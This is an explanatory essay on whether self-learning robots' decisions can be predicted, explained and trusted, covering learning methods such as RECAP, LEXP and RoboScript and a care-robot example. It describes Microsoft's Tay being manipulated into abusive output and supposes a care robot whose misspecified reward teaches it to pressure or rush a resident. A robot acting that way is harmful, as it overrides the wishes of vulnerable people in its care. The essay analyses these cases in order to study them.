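# Self-Learning Robots: Whether Their Decisions Can Be Predicted, Explained and Trusted

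## What a self-learning robot is, and why trusting one is in question

A self-learning robot changes its later choices based on the results of its earlier ones. A vacuum cleaner that records where it got stuck last week and steers around the spot is self-learning in a small way, while one that sweeps every room in the same pattern is not. Engineers want robots to learn because nobody can write down in advance everything a machine will encounter in a home, a hospital or a street. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, applied this reason to homes in a 2016 interview, Byford's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*. He said that every house has its own layout and furniture, that the same house is tidy one day and a mess the next, and that the owner has views on how to fold the clothes. He thought care robots for elderly people would be among the useful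 applications.

However, a robot that acts on months of experience can surprise the people around it, and they may be unable to find out afterwards why it did what it did. This hardly matters with a vacuum cleaner, but it matters a good deal when the robot's choices can hurt someone. *Ethical Decision Making in Robots* (2016), by Alaieri and Vellino of the University of Ottawa, argued that a self-learning robot is harder to trust because its actions are hard to predict and explain.

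### How a robot comes to have a policy

Alaieri and Vellino define a robot as a task-oriented device with sensors that can move, physically alter its surroundings and decide how to accomplish its tasks. They divide its work into five stages: the robot obtains information, analyses it, generates several possible actions, selects one and carries it out. Ethical questions arise mainly when the robot generates and selects actions, because a machine with only one possible action does not choose in any meaningful sense.

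A robot's policy is the rule that turns what it senses into what it does. A policy can be a page of if-then instructions that anyone can read, but in most learning robots it is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. The robot learns by adjusting these numbers.

A training program can adjust the network in two main ways. In learning from demonstrations, people show the robot what to do, for instance by steering its arm through the task, and the program alters the network until it produces roughly the demonstrated action in the demonstrated situation. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries different actions and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and the program makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. The reward may come late and carry little information. Hassabis's example was the board game Go, where a player makes a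 hundred moves and then learns only who won, not which moves decided the game. Engineers often combine the methods, starting a system on demonstrations and then refining it with reinforcement learning.

All this learning may stop before anyone buys the robot. A frozen system learned before release and no longer changes in use. A still-learning system keeps changing after release, either continuously or in batches. An update is any change that can alter later choices, whether to the network itself or to stored experience. A robot with a fixed network is therefore still learning if it consults a growing record of past visits before it acts. Large AI models have mostly been frozen in this sense. In an interview that CMSWire published, the interviewer said to Hassabis that current models can search the internet while "the underlying model doesn't change". Hassabis replied that DeepMind was working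 hard on the problem and had made progress on it in games, but that it was not yet clear whether those techniques would work in the real world.

Four more terms need defining because people often confuse them in everyday speech. Trust is a person's readiness to rely on the robot, whether or not the robot deserves it. Trustworthiness means that the robot deserves to be relied on for a given task. A nurse can trust an untrustworthy robot because it has a pleasant voice. An explanation is a true account of what produced a decision, in terms its audience can use. A justification is what makes the decision right or acceptable, whatever produced it. If a robot does the right thing because of a loose wire, the wire is the explanation but not the justification.

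### A resident refuses her medicine

Suppose a care robot in a nursing home brings a resident her evening blood-pressure tablet, and she says she does not want it. The robot can press her by asking again, reminding her what the tablet is for, mentioning that her daughter worries, or fetching a nurse. Or it can leave her alone and record the refusal. Over some months of doing this round, it has learned which residents agree when it asks a second time.

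An ethically relevant decision is a choice that can harm, benefit, wrong or respect someone, and the robot's decision here could do any of these. The resident may benefit from taking the dose and may be harmed by missing it. If she is clear-headed and has made up her mind, pressing her can wrong her even if the tablet then does her good, while accepting her refusal respects her. But if she is confused this evening and is refusing something she wanted yesterday, walking away looks more like neglect. Leaving is also a choice, so the robot has no neutral option.

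Alaieri and Vellino consider two kinds of moral theory that a designer might build into a robot. A utilitarian robot would estimate the consequences of pressing and of leaving, and pick whichever does more good overall. A deontological robot would follow duties that hold whatever the consequences. For these duties, they use the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules, which include "do not deprive of freedom" and "do your duty". Those two rules conflict in the resident's room. Alaieri and Vellino grant that rules can conflict, and say that the robot would need some way to resolve the conflict, as people do.

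A robot that learns still faces this difficulty, because someone has to choose what it is rewarded for. The rules of Go define a win, but there is no settled definition of a good outcome when a care robot and a resident disagree about a tablet. Chouard warned in *The Go Files*, a 2016 series in *Nature*, that anyone who hands real-world decisions to AI systems must first define the "winning positions" those systems are to reach, and called this a political issue, not an engineering one. A care robot rewarded for every swallowed tablet will tend to learn to press the resident, while one rewarded for calm evenings will tend to learn to give up early, and the resident might reasonably object to either.

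### The argument of 2016

Alaieri and Vellino make their case in running prose. Set out as premises, it comes to this:

1. People may trust a robot with ethically relevant decisions only if they can judge whether those decisions are justified.
2. To judge this, people must be able to predict the robot's decisions beforehand and to explain them afterwards.
3. A robot whose choices depend on its past experience may allow neither prediction nor explanation.

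Therefore a self-learning robot is harder to trust.

The conclusion is only that people may be unable to predict or explain the robot's decisions, and that the robot is harder to trust. This leaves open the possibility that some self-learning robots deserve trust and that people could come to know it. The argument depends mostly on the link between judging a decision and explaining it. Alaieri and Vellino hold that a person without a coherent explanation cannot assess whether the decision was valid, and so has no grounds for trust, even if the robot chose correctly and nobody recognised it.

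People can sometimes predict a robot's decision without being able to explain it, or the reverse, so the argument is loose in pairing prediction with explanation. A night nurse who has watched the care robot for a year may know that it gives up after the second refusal without knowing why. A technician with access to the logs may be able to explain a choice that nobody foresaw. Alaieri and Vellino also ask for decisions that are "deterministic and predictable", as though the first guaranteed the second. A frozen neural network can be deterministic, giving the same output for the same input every time, but people may still have no way to know that output without running it.

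The word "trust" also needs clarifying. Alaieri and Vellino write that a good explanation could be "the foundation for inducing human trust", and that such explanations might impress people. But a fluent false explanation would impress people too, and would lead them to trust a robot without good reason. The argument works better as a claim that good reasons for relying on a robot are harder to get when the robot is self-learning.

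Alaieri and Vellino name two sources of trust. One is the ability to predict and explain a robot's decisions, and the other is repeated good experience with them. People often rely on the second, as when patients who cannot follow their surgeon's reasoning go by the surgeon's record. If a long record of good decisions can justify trust by itself, then the premise that judging a robot's decisions requires being able to predict and explain them is too strong, and we might be justified in trusting a robot with an excellent record even if no one can explain its decisions. Alaieri and Vellino seem to require both sources, since they go on to say that there are no grounds for trust without an explanation, but they do not argue that a good record alone is worthless.

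A sharper objection to self-learning robots is that their track record may not apply after an update. If the care robot handled three hundred refusals well but was updated last night, that record is evidence about the old policy. How well it predicts the robot's behavior now depends on how much the update changed, which the nurse cannot see.

Alaieri and Vellino (2017) kept to their main argument but extended the demand from robots to software bots, and named users, manufacturers and lawmakers as the people who need to understand how the decisions are made. In his doctoral thesis, *Ethics in Social Autonomous Robots*, Alaieri (2018) added that socially accepted ethical principles must govern the decisions, and that their role in those decisions must be transparent and explainable.

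### Rules from above, habits from below

A robot can make ethical choices without learning how. Alaieri and Vellino distinguish between top-down and bottom-up design, following the machine ethicist Colin Allen and his colleagues. In top-down design, the programmer decides what ethical behaviour is and writes it in, and the machine only has to work out when each rule applies. The care robot might have a rule never to ask more than twice, and another to call a nurse whenever someone refuses a medicine on a critical list. People can use these rules to predict and explain its behaviour.

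In bottom-up design, the machine learns its standards from experience. It might learn by trial and error, which Alaieri and Vellino call unsupervised learning but is usually called reinforcement learning. Or engineers might train it on examples of situations paired with the right responses. A bottom-up care robot that has dealt with several hundred refusals could handle them more delicately than any rule-writer could have specified. It could also learn to nag residents who are too tired to resist.

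Alaieri and Vellino ultimately recommend a hybrid design that combines the approaches. Fixed rules would predictably prevent catastrophic ethical failures by forbidding the robot to consider some actions or requiring it to consider others, and the robot would keep learning within those limits. They think a robot can be predictable enough to trust if people know what it will never do, even when they cannot say which permitted action it will take next.

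The paper defines a bottom-up machine as one that can modify its own decision-making through the experience it acquires. This definition causes trouble later because it covers both robots whose policy was learned in a laboratory and then fixed, and robots whose policy is still changing. The paper's two examples include one of each.

### Tay and AlphaGo

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft ran on Twitter. According to Alaieri and Vellino, Microsoft designed it to adapt what it wrote to what its followers sent it, its programmers could not predict the result, and users easily "vandalized" it into producing sexist and racist remarks. Tay illustrates Alaieri and Vellino's fear that a machine that is acceptable on release can become unacceptable through its experience in use, although it had no body and so was not a robot by their definition.

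Tay is not a very good example of a failure of explanation. Alaieri and Vellino explain in a sentence that people fed the program abuse and that it was built to adapt to what people fed it. Nobody may be able to say which messages led to which remark, but the broad cause was clear soon afterwards, and the difficulty was that it had not been clear beforehand.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a different sort of case. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, whom Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, called the best player of the past decade, and won four. Chris Maddison, who contributed to the program, described its workings in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. A policy network, trained to mimic the preferences of human experts, proposes moves worth exploring. The program looks ahead along those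 lines, and a value network estimates the chance of winning from the positions it reaches. (Alaieri and Vellino have the two networks the wrong way round, which does not affect their point.)

They argue that even the developers found it hard to know why AlphaGo made its mistakes and its brilliant moves, and the match largely supports this. The 37th move of the second game astonished professional players. The developers could get some information about it from the program. According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose that move. But that probability doesn't explain why the move was good. When AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Maddison said it was difficult to tell which weakness had caused the loss.

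None of this happened because AlphaGo was changing as it played. The evidence from Seoul is indirect, but all of it suggests that the program did not change during the match. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports that, after the fourth game, Hassabis said the team would work out the cause of the errors once they got to London, and Maddison expected to spend the following weeks going through the games to see how to improve the program. The British Go Association also notes that the fourth game opened with the same eleven moves as the second, as one would expect of an unchanged program, although a slightly altered one might have done the same.

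AlphaGo changed before its match against Lee, which led people to misjudge it. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. Professionals studied those games and gave it a 5 to 10 per cent chance of winning any one game against Lee, the University of Toronto reports. But AlphaGo kept training for months after it played Fan. Maddison said the team knew how strong it had been in October, but not how strong it now was against a player of Lee's standing. The professionals may have judged the October program quite fairly, but Lee played a later version.

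Tay was a problem because its behaviour changed, and AlphaGo was a problem during the match because its decisions were opaque. In the 2016 argument, both count as one problem, learning from experience, but a care robot could have either without the other. One robot might keep a tally for each resident of how often a second request succeeded, and ask again whenever the figure was above half. Its behaviour would shift from week to week, but any nurse could read the tally and see why. Another might run a large neural network that was trained last year and has been frozen since. It would treat the same refusal the same way in December as in June, but nobody in the building could say why it pressed one resident and let her neighbour sleep. The nursing home could at least test the frozen robot at length and rely on the results staying valid, whereas it would have to check the other robot's tally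 every week.

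## How past experience changes what a robot does

A nurse who suspects that the care robot has picked up a bad habit needs to know where to look for it. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that adapt while in use, describes three places where a robot can keep what it has learned. It can change its weights, the adjustable numbers in its neural network. It can add to a stored record that it consults the next time it has to choose. Or it can rewrite the programs it runs. The survey notes that the place affects how long the learning lasts and what it takes to reset the robot.

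The nurse would want to read what the robot learned, and to undo it if it is bad. She would also want to know when the robot learned it, because if it began pressing residents harder in March, it may have learned to do so from something that happened in February. How much of this she can do depends on where the robot stored what it learned.

### Practice that changes the weights

Most robot learning changes the weights, and RECAP is a recent example. This method trains a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a worded instruction into robot movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence announced RECAP in November 2025, and *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), presented at a robotics conference the following July, describes it more fully. A two-armed robot with simple grippers and three cameras, trained this way, folded laundry, assembled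 cardboard boxes and made espresso.

Engineers usually train such models on human demonstrations, but the resulting robots succeed only some of the time. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) attributes this to the small mistakes any trained robot makes. Each one puts the robot in a situation slightly different from those in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake. Practice could fix this, but a robot that simply copied its own past behaviour would learn to repeat its errors, so it needs a way to tell which of its past actions were good. As in Go, the action that decided the outcome may come long before the end. If the espresso robot can't fit the coffee holder into the machine, the mistake may have been the angle at which it picked the holder up.

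RECAP begins with a reward. A person watches each attempt and marks it as a success or a failure, and the program then gives every time step a score:

- 0 at the final step, if the attempt succeeded
- −C at the final step, if the attempt failed, where C is a large penalty that the engineers choose
- −1 at every other step

The robot therefore scores highest when it succeeds quickly. An attempt that succeeds after 2,000 steps scores −2,000, one that succeeds after 3,000 steps scores −3,000, and a failed attempt scores much lower because of the penalty.

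This score covers a whole attempt, so the program still has to work out which actions contributed to it. To do this, it trains a second, smaller network, called a value function, on the recorded attempts. The value function takes the current camera images and the instruction as input and estimates the score still to come. When an attempt is going well, the estimate is roughly minus the number of steps left until success.

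Suppose the estimate is −100, so the robot seems to be about 100 steps from finishing. It makes a grasp that takes ten steps, which loses it 10 points, and the estimate rises to −80. The grasp brought the robot twenty steps closer to finishing in only ten steps, so it did 10 points better than expected (−10 − 80 + 100 = 10). If the shirt had slipped and the estimate had fallen to −150, the result would have been −60 (−10 − 150 + 100 = −60). Engineers call this number the advantage of the action.

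The program next turns the advantage into a label. If the number is above a threshold for the task, the program labels the training example "Advantage: positive". Otherwise, it uses "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on all the labeled examples, good and bad, and learns which kinds of action go with each label. When the robot is operating, the program always gives it the positive label, and the robot produces the kind of action that went with that label in training.

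A human operator can also take over during an attempt and show the robot how to recover. The program labels these corrections as positive without using the value function. Amin and colleagues chose this approach, although they acknowledge that operators do not always act optimally.

The robot then collects more attempts, the program adds them to the earlier ones, and training runs again on the larger collection. Each round starts from the pre-trained model, which learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots, rather than from the previous round's policy. Amin and colleagues found that this helped to avoid drift, an unintended, gradual change over many rounds.

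The policy stays the same between training rounds. A RECAP robot in a nursing home would follow one fixed policy for some weeks and then switch to another on a particular day.

### What the practice achieved

The robots improved with a modest amount of practice. Four robots made 300 attempts at folding T-shirts in each of two rounds, with no human corrections. The first round raised the success rate above 90 per cent, and the second mainly made the robots faster. Over both rounds, the number of shirts folded successfully per hour rose by about half.

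Amin and colleagues also tested whether practice could remove one fault. They laid each T-shirt on the table in a position from which the robot often folded it wrongly, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time from that position, though this doesn't show how often it folds shirts correctly in general. The result shows that a robot can learn from its own attempts to avoid a specific fault, at least when someone has identified the fault and can set up the situation that triggers it.

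Results on the box task were more mixed. Each round used 600 attempts without help and 360 in which an operator could step in. The success rate rose in both rounds, but the number of boxes finished per hour fell after the first round and then roughly doubled in the second. The first update therefore made the robot more reliable but slower, and a factory manager who cared most about output would have preferred the old policy.

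The robot practised and was tested in the same setting, so the results are useful to a factory that wants its own boxes assembled. They are weaker evidence of how the robot would perform elsewhere, although it also folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

### What the reward leaves out

RECAP's reward depends only on whether an attempt succeeds and how long it takes. A robot that bumps a bystander while folding a shirt well gets the same reward as one that doesn't, unless the person marking the attempt counts the bump as a failure. The markers did consider the quality of the fold and damage to the box as well as whether the task was finished, but they combined all of this into a single mark of success or failure. The robot also learns from operators' corrections, which are separate from the reward, so an operator who steers the arm away from a bystander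 gives it an example to learn from.

A penalty for time taken would push a care robot to finish quickly, whatever its engineers counted as success. If they counted only a swallowed tablet, the robot would lose points for every second it waited for the resident to think, and it would tend to learn to hurry her. If they also counted a properly recorded refusal, the quickest way to succeed would be to accept the first "no" and leave.

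The nurse could not find either habit by reading the weights. The 2025 model builds on a network with five billion weights, and no single one stands for "hurry the resident". If the manufacturer told her when it installed an update, she could date the change to that update, but she could not tell from the weights which evenings had caused it. Estimating that takes separate methods, which a later section covers.

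Undoing a change is easier, up to a point. If the manufacturer kept last month's weights, it can restore them, but the robot then also loses everything useful it has learned since. RECAP allows a more selective fix. Each round of training starts again from the pre-trained model, so engineers could delete the offending recordings and retrain. A round took about 200 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip on average, with a range of 20 to 520 hours, which is too much to repeat after every complaint. Retraining also wouldn't remove every trace of the problem, because the remaining data would include later recordings that the robot made while following the bad policy.

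### Thirty homes without learning

Helix 2.5, a neural network that the company Figure built for its humanoid robot, also stores its experience in its weights, but they do not change during use. In September 2026, Figure published results from testing it in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Gulf News notes that these results are the company's own and have not been independently peer reviewed.

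Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes a test in which the robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. Figure had collected no data in any of the 30 homes used, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot. For each task, Figure used the same fixed version of the network in every home. An attempt failed if the robot left any part of the task unfinished, such as one toy on the living room floor, or if a person stepped in for safety.

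The robot completed 237 of its 420 attempts, or 56 per cent, according to Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Figure calls the result "zero-shot". The homes and objects were new to the robot, but it had already trained on all three tasks, including making a bed, in other places, as Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* explains.

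Figure also measured the effect of earlier experience by training two networks with the same design on the same data for the three tasks. One started from random weights, and the other had first trained on Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of people going about everyday activities. The network without Index succeeded 9 per cent of the time (Леви's column gives 8.3), against 56 per cent for the network with it. Most of a robot's ability can therefore come from past experience even when the robot is a frozen system. The 183 failures in the 30 homes did not change the policy.

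A robot with a frozen policy can still adjust as it works. Infobae reports that the robot stepped back to reposition itself, and walked around a bed to straighten a fold that had gone wrong. Its cameras showed a different scene after each movement, and the same policy gives different actions for different scenes. Straightening the fold was a reaction to the bed in front of it, whereas a robot that makes the bed differently on Tuesday because of how Monday went has learned. Helix 2.5 only reacted in these tests. A household watching it for a week might not notice the difference, but last week's test results may not still apply to a robot that has learned since then.

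The RECAP robot practised one way of laying out a shirt on one kind of table, while Figure's robot had to walk around strangers' bedrooms, so RECAP's 97 per cent against Figure's 56 doesn't show that robots should keep learning. The two cases do show that a buyer has to choose between a robot that practises on site and one whose policy is frozen. Practice can make a robot reliable at the local task, but policies at different sites will come to differ. A frozen system has the same policy, and so the same faults, at every site.

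### Lessons in a written record

*Learning from Physical Experience* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXP, a system built at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the robotics company xdof.ai. LEXP keeps learning while its network, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, stays fixed. Only the text that the network receives before each decision changes.

Before each movement, LEXP gives the model the task, the current camera images, the positions of the arms, a history of recent actions and their results, and a short piece of advice. The model replies with one movement command and a note of what the movement is meant to achieve. The robot carries out the command and the cameras record what happened. A planner divides the task into smaller steps and suggests a method for the current one. An experience module compares what the robot did with what the images show and writes the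 advice for the next movement.

The experience module also writes lessons. The history holds only a limited number of recent interactions, so anything older disappears from it unless a lesson preserves it. Each lesson is a structured entry that records:

- what the robot tried or observed, and what followed
- when the lesson applies, and what would make it invalid
- which later decision it could help with
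- what the evidence does not establish, and which other explanations remain open
- the identifiers of the interactions that support it
- the earlier lesson that it replaces, if there is one

Before a later move, the experience module checks which lessons fit the current scene and includes them in its advice. If a lesson conflicts with what the cameras show, the cameras take precedence.

In one task, the robot had to pick up pieces of bread with tongs. On its first attempt, it could not see the tips of the tongs properly and did not turn the tool for a better view until 333 seconds had passed. LEXP stored a lesson about when to do this and what to check. In the next two attempts, the robot moved the camera on its free wrist to look at the tips after 88 and 83 seconds. Anyone can read the lesson and see how it relates to the change.

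Zeng and colleagues tested a model on 12 tasks, with three attempts at each. It succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts without lessons or a history of what it had just done, in 19 with the history alone, and in 23 with the full LEXP system. Most of the improvement therefore came from the history. The four additional successes with the full system could easily be due to chance.

On three of the longer tasks, the full LEXP system succeeded in 7 of 9 attempts, compared with 3 of 9 without the stored lessons and 4 of 9 without the planner. This suggests that the lessons matter, but these three tasks were favourable to LEXP. With the history alone, the robot had also succeeded in 3 of 9 attempts on them, so they account for LEXP's entire gain of four successful attempts across all twelve tasks. On the other nine tasks taken together, LEXP did no better than the history alone, and on two of them, sweeping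 up debris and folding a towel, the robot never succeeded under any condition.

### What a nurse could do with the record

A care robot built like this might store the lesson that a certain resident took her tablet on the second request, with notes that this applies after dinner and is untested when she is tired. A nurse could read this without any training in AI, and could follow the identifiers to the interaction logs for the evenings it came from. If she thought the lesson was bad, she could delete it, and the model would no longer receive it from the next decision onwards. She might have to look for later lessons based on it, but she would not have to retrain anything.

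Someone who has read the robot's lessons would still not know exactly what it will do with them, because a large neural network decides how to act on them. Zeng and colleagues gave three different models a history of their own attempts at picking up small objects. Astra went from 0 successes in 9 attempts to 8, and Opus 5.5 from 0 to 4, while Sol 5.6 went from 1 to 0. The same sort of record can greatly improve one model's performance without helping another. If the manufacturer replaces the model, the robot may therefore behave differently even though its recorded lessons have not changed.

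Lessons can also become misleading when they are reworded. Before a new attempt, LEXP can select and shorten the lessons from earlier ones. Its instructions are to keep the limits of each lesson, since dropping them "is how a local result becomes a rule". In a nursing home, for example, "She agreed on the second request after dinner on Tuesday" could be shortened to "she agrees on the second request", and the robot might then start to press her every night.

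### Programs that a robot rewrites

A robot can also keep its experience as software. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboScript, a system in which the weights again stay fixed. RoboScript splits task demonstrations into elementary movements and checks which of these its existing functions can produce. For each movement they cannot produce, a coding agent (an AI model that writes and runs software) writes a new function, called a skill. A test program runs the skill in the original scene and then in other layouts to check that it works without relying on fixed positions. When new skills stop filling such gaps, the system freezes the set of skills.

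RoboScript then learns each task by rehearsing it in a simulator, starting from a single demonstration. It writes what it learns into a text document that covers the objects, the stages of the task, how to grasp things and what went wrong before. After a failure, it revises a copy of the document and keeps the revision only if the robot succeeds in the case it had failed. Finally, it freezes the document too, and the robot uses it to perform the task. On 50 simulated tasks, RoboScript succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 61.7 per cent for the best policy that other researchers had trained in the usual way, with 50 demonstrations per task.

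Code has an advantage over both weights and advice because a computer executes it exactly. If a care robot's program has a line that calls a nurse after a second refusal, the robot will call one whenever the program reaches that line and the condition is met. A programmer can read the line, see in version control when it was added, and remove it by restoring the previous file. A nurse would probably need the programmer's help to do this. In RoboScript, however, the code is only part of the policy, because a large model still chooses which skill to use based on the scene.

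Even readable updates can do harm. RoboScript can review its own results after a round of tests and write guidance for the next round. Fang and colleagues report that, on difficult tasks, each round of guidance rescued more attempts than it caused to fail. Results improved on average, but some attempts failed that would otherwise have succeeded. In a nursing home, those failures might all affect the same resident.

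A manufacturer may well use weights, records and programs in one robot, which makes a bad lesson harder to undo. Suppose the nurse deletes the lesson from the record, but the manufacturer has already retrained the network on recordings of the same evenings. The deletion leaves the lesson's effect in the weights. To undo it fully, someone would have to know every part of the robot that the experience had changed.

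### The same experiences in a different order

A robot's behavior can depend on the order of its experiences, so knowing what those experiences were is not always enough to predict what it will do. This is easiest to see in a robot much simpler than those above.

Suppose that a care robot keeps one number for the value of pressing a resident who refuses her tablet. It starts at 0. When pressing goes well the outcome counts as +1, and when it upsets the resident the outcome counts as −1. After each outcome, the robot moves its number halfway towards it:

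new value = old value + ½ × (outcome − old value)

The robot also has a value for leaving the resident alone, which stays at 0.2. Its engineers make it press at the first three refusals, whatever the two values are, so that it has outcomes to learn from. After that, it chooses the action with the higher value. If pressing goes well twice and badly once in those three trials, the bad outcome can come first, second or third.

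| Order of outcomes | After the first | After the second | After the third | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.125 | leaves |
| +1, −1, +1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.375 | presses |
| −1, +1, +1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | presses |

The rule makes the latest outcome count for half of the value, the one before it for a quarter, and the earliest for an eighth. Two robots that left the factory identical can therefore treat the same resident differently if they have had the same three experiences in a different order. A robot whose bad evening came last is still strongly affected by it.

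The order matters because of the rule, not because of learning itself. A robot that took a plain average of the three outcomes would get one third in any order and would always press. Engineers often prefer a rule that favours recent outcomes because residents change, and what worked in spring may not work in autumn. They could also make the robot move its value only a tenth of the way towards each outcome. The first and last orders would then give 0.071 and 0.109, and both robots would leave, mostly because the designer had set the starting value at 0 and it had hardly moved.

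The robot in this example chooses entirely on the basis of its past, yet anyone who has the starting value, the rule and the outcomes in order can predict and explain its choices by hand. An accurate monthly report that pressing "worked in two cases out of three" would not be enough, because it leaves out the order of the outcomes. The example bears on Alaieri and Vellino's argument that a robot whose choices depend on past experience may allow neither prediction nor explanation.

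Order can matter in larger systems too, although their calculations are too large to do by hand. When a network trains on one batch of experience after another, the latest batch may influence it most, and it may forget older skills. RECAP should reduce this problem because it starts afresh in each round and trains on old and new attempts together. In LEXP, a new lesson can replace an old one, so the robot's final lesson may depend on which evening came last.

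The effect of a small difference in order can also grow. The robot that now presses keeps collecting outcomes, so its value for pressing will fall if pressing starts to upset people. The robot that now leaves gets no new outcomes from pressing, so its value for pressing stays at −0.125, even if the resident was upset that evening only because she had a headache. It could correct the estimate by pressing now and then, but it would be doing so when it predicts that pressing will upset the resident.

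## What can be predicted before a learning robot acts

The care robot that kept a single number for pressing a resident was easy to predict, because a nurse could work out its next choice on paper. She can't do this for a robot controlled by a network of several billion weights, but she may still be able to predict a good deal about it, depending on what she wants to know.

### An act, a rate or a limit

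The nurse might want to predict a single act, such as whether the robot will press the resident in room 12 to take her tablet if she refuses it tonight. She might settle for a rate, such as how many of the next thousand refusals in the home the robot will handle badly. Or she might only want to know a limit, something the robot will never do, such as ask a fourth time.

A robot can be predictable in one of these ways and not in the others. Suppose that after a refusal the care robot rolls a die, asks once more if it lands on six, and otherwise leaves. Nobody can predict what it will do tonight, but over a year it will ask again after about one refusal in six, and it will never ask a third time.

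A rule with no randomness can still be hard to predict. Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply the result by four, and repeat. The tenth result is about 0.04 if the starting number is 0.300, but about 0.62 if it is 0.301. A robot that took its starting number from a sensor, and pressed the resident whenever the tenth result was above one half, would be deterministic. But a nurse who could measure the starting number only to two decimal places could do no better than guess what the robot would do. The determinism that Alaieri and Vellino asked for would help an engineer reproduce a fault, but it wouldn't help the nurse predict the robot's action.

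Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, wrote that people would like a robot's manual to guarantee how it will behave in normal conditions, but that manufacturers may be unable to offer this. The closest theoretical guarantee they found was "probably approximately correct" learning, a branch of mathematics that can show, for some problems, that a learner will very probably end up with a rule that is seldom wrong. But the mathematics doesn't cover how bad the rare errors are, and Marino and Tamburrini point out that they could be disastrous. A care robot that mishandles one refusal in ten thousand might ask the resident once too often to take a tablet, or it might force the tablet into the resident's mouth.

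### Chance and small differences

Many robot policies have some randomness built in. In one common design, the policy starts each movement from random numbers and refines them into a path for the arm, so the same scene can lead to different movements. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which the simulated scenes stayed fixed and only the policy's random numbers varied. The average success rate shifted noticeably over ten repetitions, even with more trials than researchers usually run.

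Engineers can also fix the random numbers by reusing the seed, the number from which the computer generates them, but some variation remains. *WorldToken* (2026) reports three evaluations of each of 50 policies, all using the same 1,150 episodes and the same seeds. A policy's highest and lowest success rates typically differed by 1.4 percentage points, and by 4.1 at most.

These are small changes in a rate. Single acts on a real robot are much less repeatable, as Cowling (2026) found in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, a study at the Danish company fysical.ai. Cowling trained four kinds of policy to make a cheap robot arm pick up a green ball and put it in a basket, and scored 1,340 attempts. In twelve cases, Cowling ran the same policy twice from the same ten arrangements of the balls. The outcome changed in 40 of the 120 pairs of attempts, compared with about 44 expected if every attempt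 had been an independent draw at the policy's average success rate. Knowing that the arm had succeeded from a given arrangement therefore helped only a little in predicting whether it would succeed again. The total successes out of ten were steadier, differing by two on average between the two runs.

The policy's random numbers may not be the only cause of this. Nobody can put a felt ball back in exactly the same place, and a tiny difference at the start of a movement may decide whether the gripper closes on the ball or beside it. But robots are usually less sensitive to such differences than the rule that multiplies a number by one minus itself, because they look at the scene again as they work and can often correct an error before it grows.

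### Situations that the tests left out

Cowling recorded the demonstrations at about 500 lux and ran the main tests in the room's ordinary light, which was dimmer. A person could do the task equally well in either. One of the designs, Diffusion Policy, started moving in 16 of 50 attempts in the brighter light and 2 of 50 in the dimmer light. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, started about equally often in both and succeeded slightly less often in the brighter light. Cowling could have detected the change in lighting with a light meter, but could not have predicted from the reading which policy would do worse.

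The usual way to look for such failures without running the robot is to keep some human demonstrations out of training and measure how closely the policy's proposed movements match them. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, checked this method against 930 attempts on the arm. Among policies trained on 200 demonstrations, the ranking was nearly reversed. The designs that matched the human best tended to do worst, and the best match came from a design that succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. The comparison was not quite fair, since Cowling scored the designs over movements of different lengths. A more serious problem was that the arm's most common failure was never leaving its resting position, and a recording of a person doing the task can't contain that failure because the person always moved. Once SmolVLA's arm had started moving, the method predicted its success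 quite well.

Marino and Tamburrini described the general difficulty twenty years earlier. A good test result supports a prediction only if the test cases represent the situations the robot will face, and they thought this assumption was as hard to justify as any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, a manufacturer might test the care robot on alert volunteers in the afternoon, but the robot might then meet a feverish resident who mistakes it for her late husband.

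### New versions of the same policy

After an update, people may be unable to predict the new policy even if they know exactly which data went into it. Cowling trained several copies of each policy on identical demonstrations and changed only the seed, which affects things like the order in which the program goes through the data. Four copies of SmolVLA trained on 50 demonstrations succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times out of ten. Four copies trained on 200 demonstrations differed mainly in whether the arm moved at all. It started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts. Ten attempts per copy is very few, but chance alone would produce such a wide spread in how often the arm started in only about one in a thousand such experiments. Checking how well the four copies matched the human demonstrations would not have revealed this difference, because they all matched equally well to within about 1 per cent.

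Copies of other designs varied much less. Cowling found no detectable difference between copies of π0.5, a larger model from Physical Intelligence. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) reports success rates in simulation of 77.2 to 80.0 per cent across five copies of one model and 75.5 to 79.0 per cent across five copies of another. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports results for three copies on each of four simulated tasks. By the end of training, all three could stack cubes every time, while their success at picking up and placing a cylinder ranged from 82.5 to 92.5 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 40 attempts per copy. Large differences between training runs are therefore not inevitable, but a manufacturer has to train several copies to find out whether its own design has them.

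This matters for a robot that practises by a method like RECAP, because each update is a fresh training run with new data and new random numbers.

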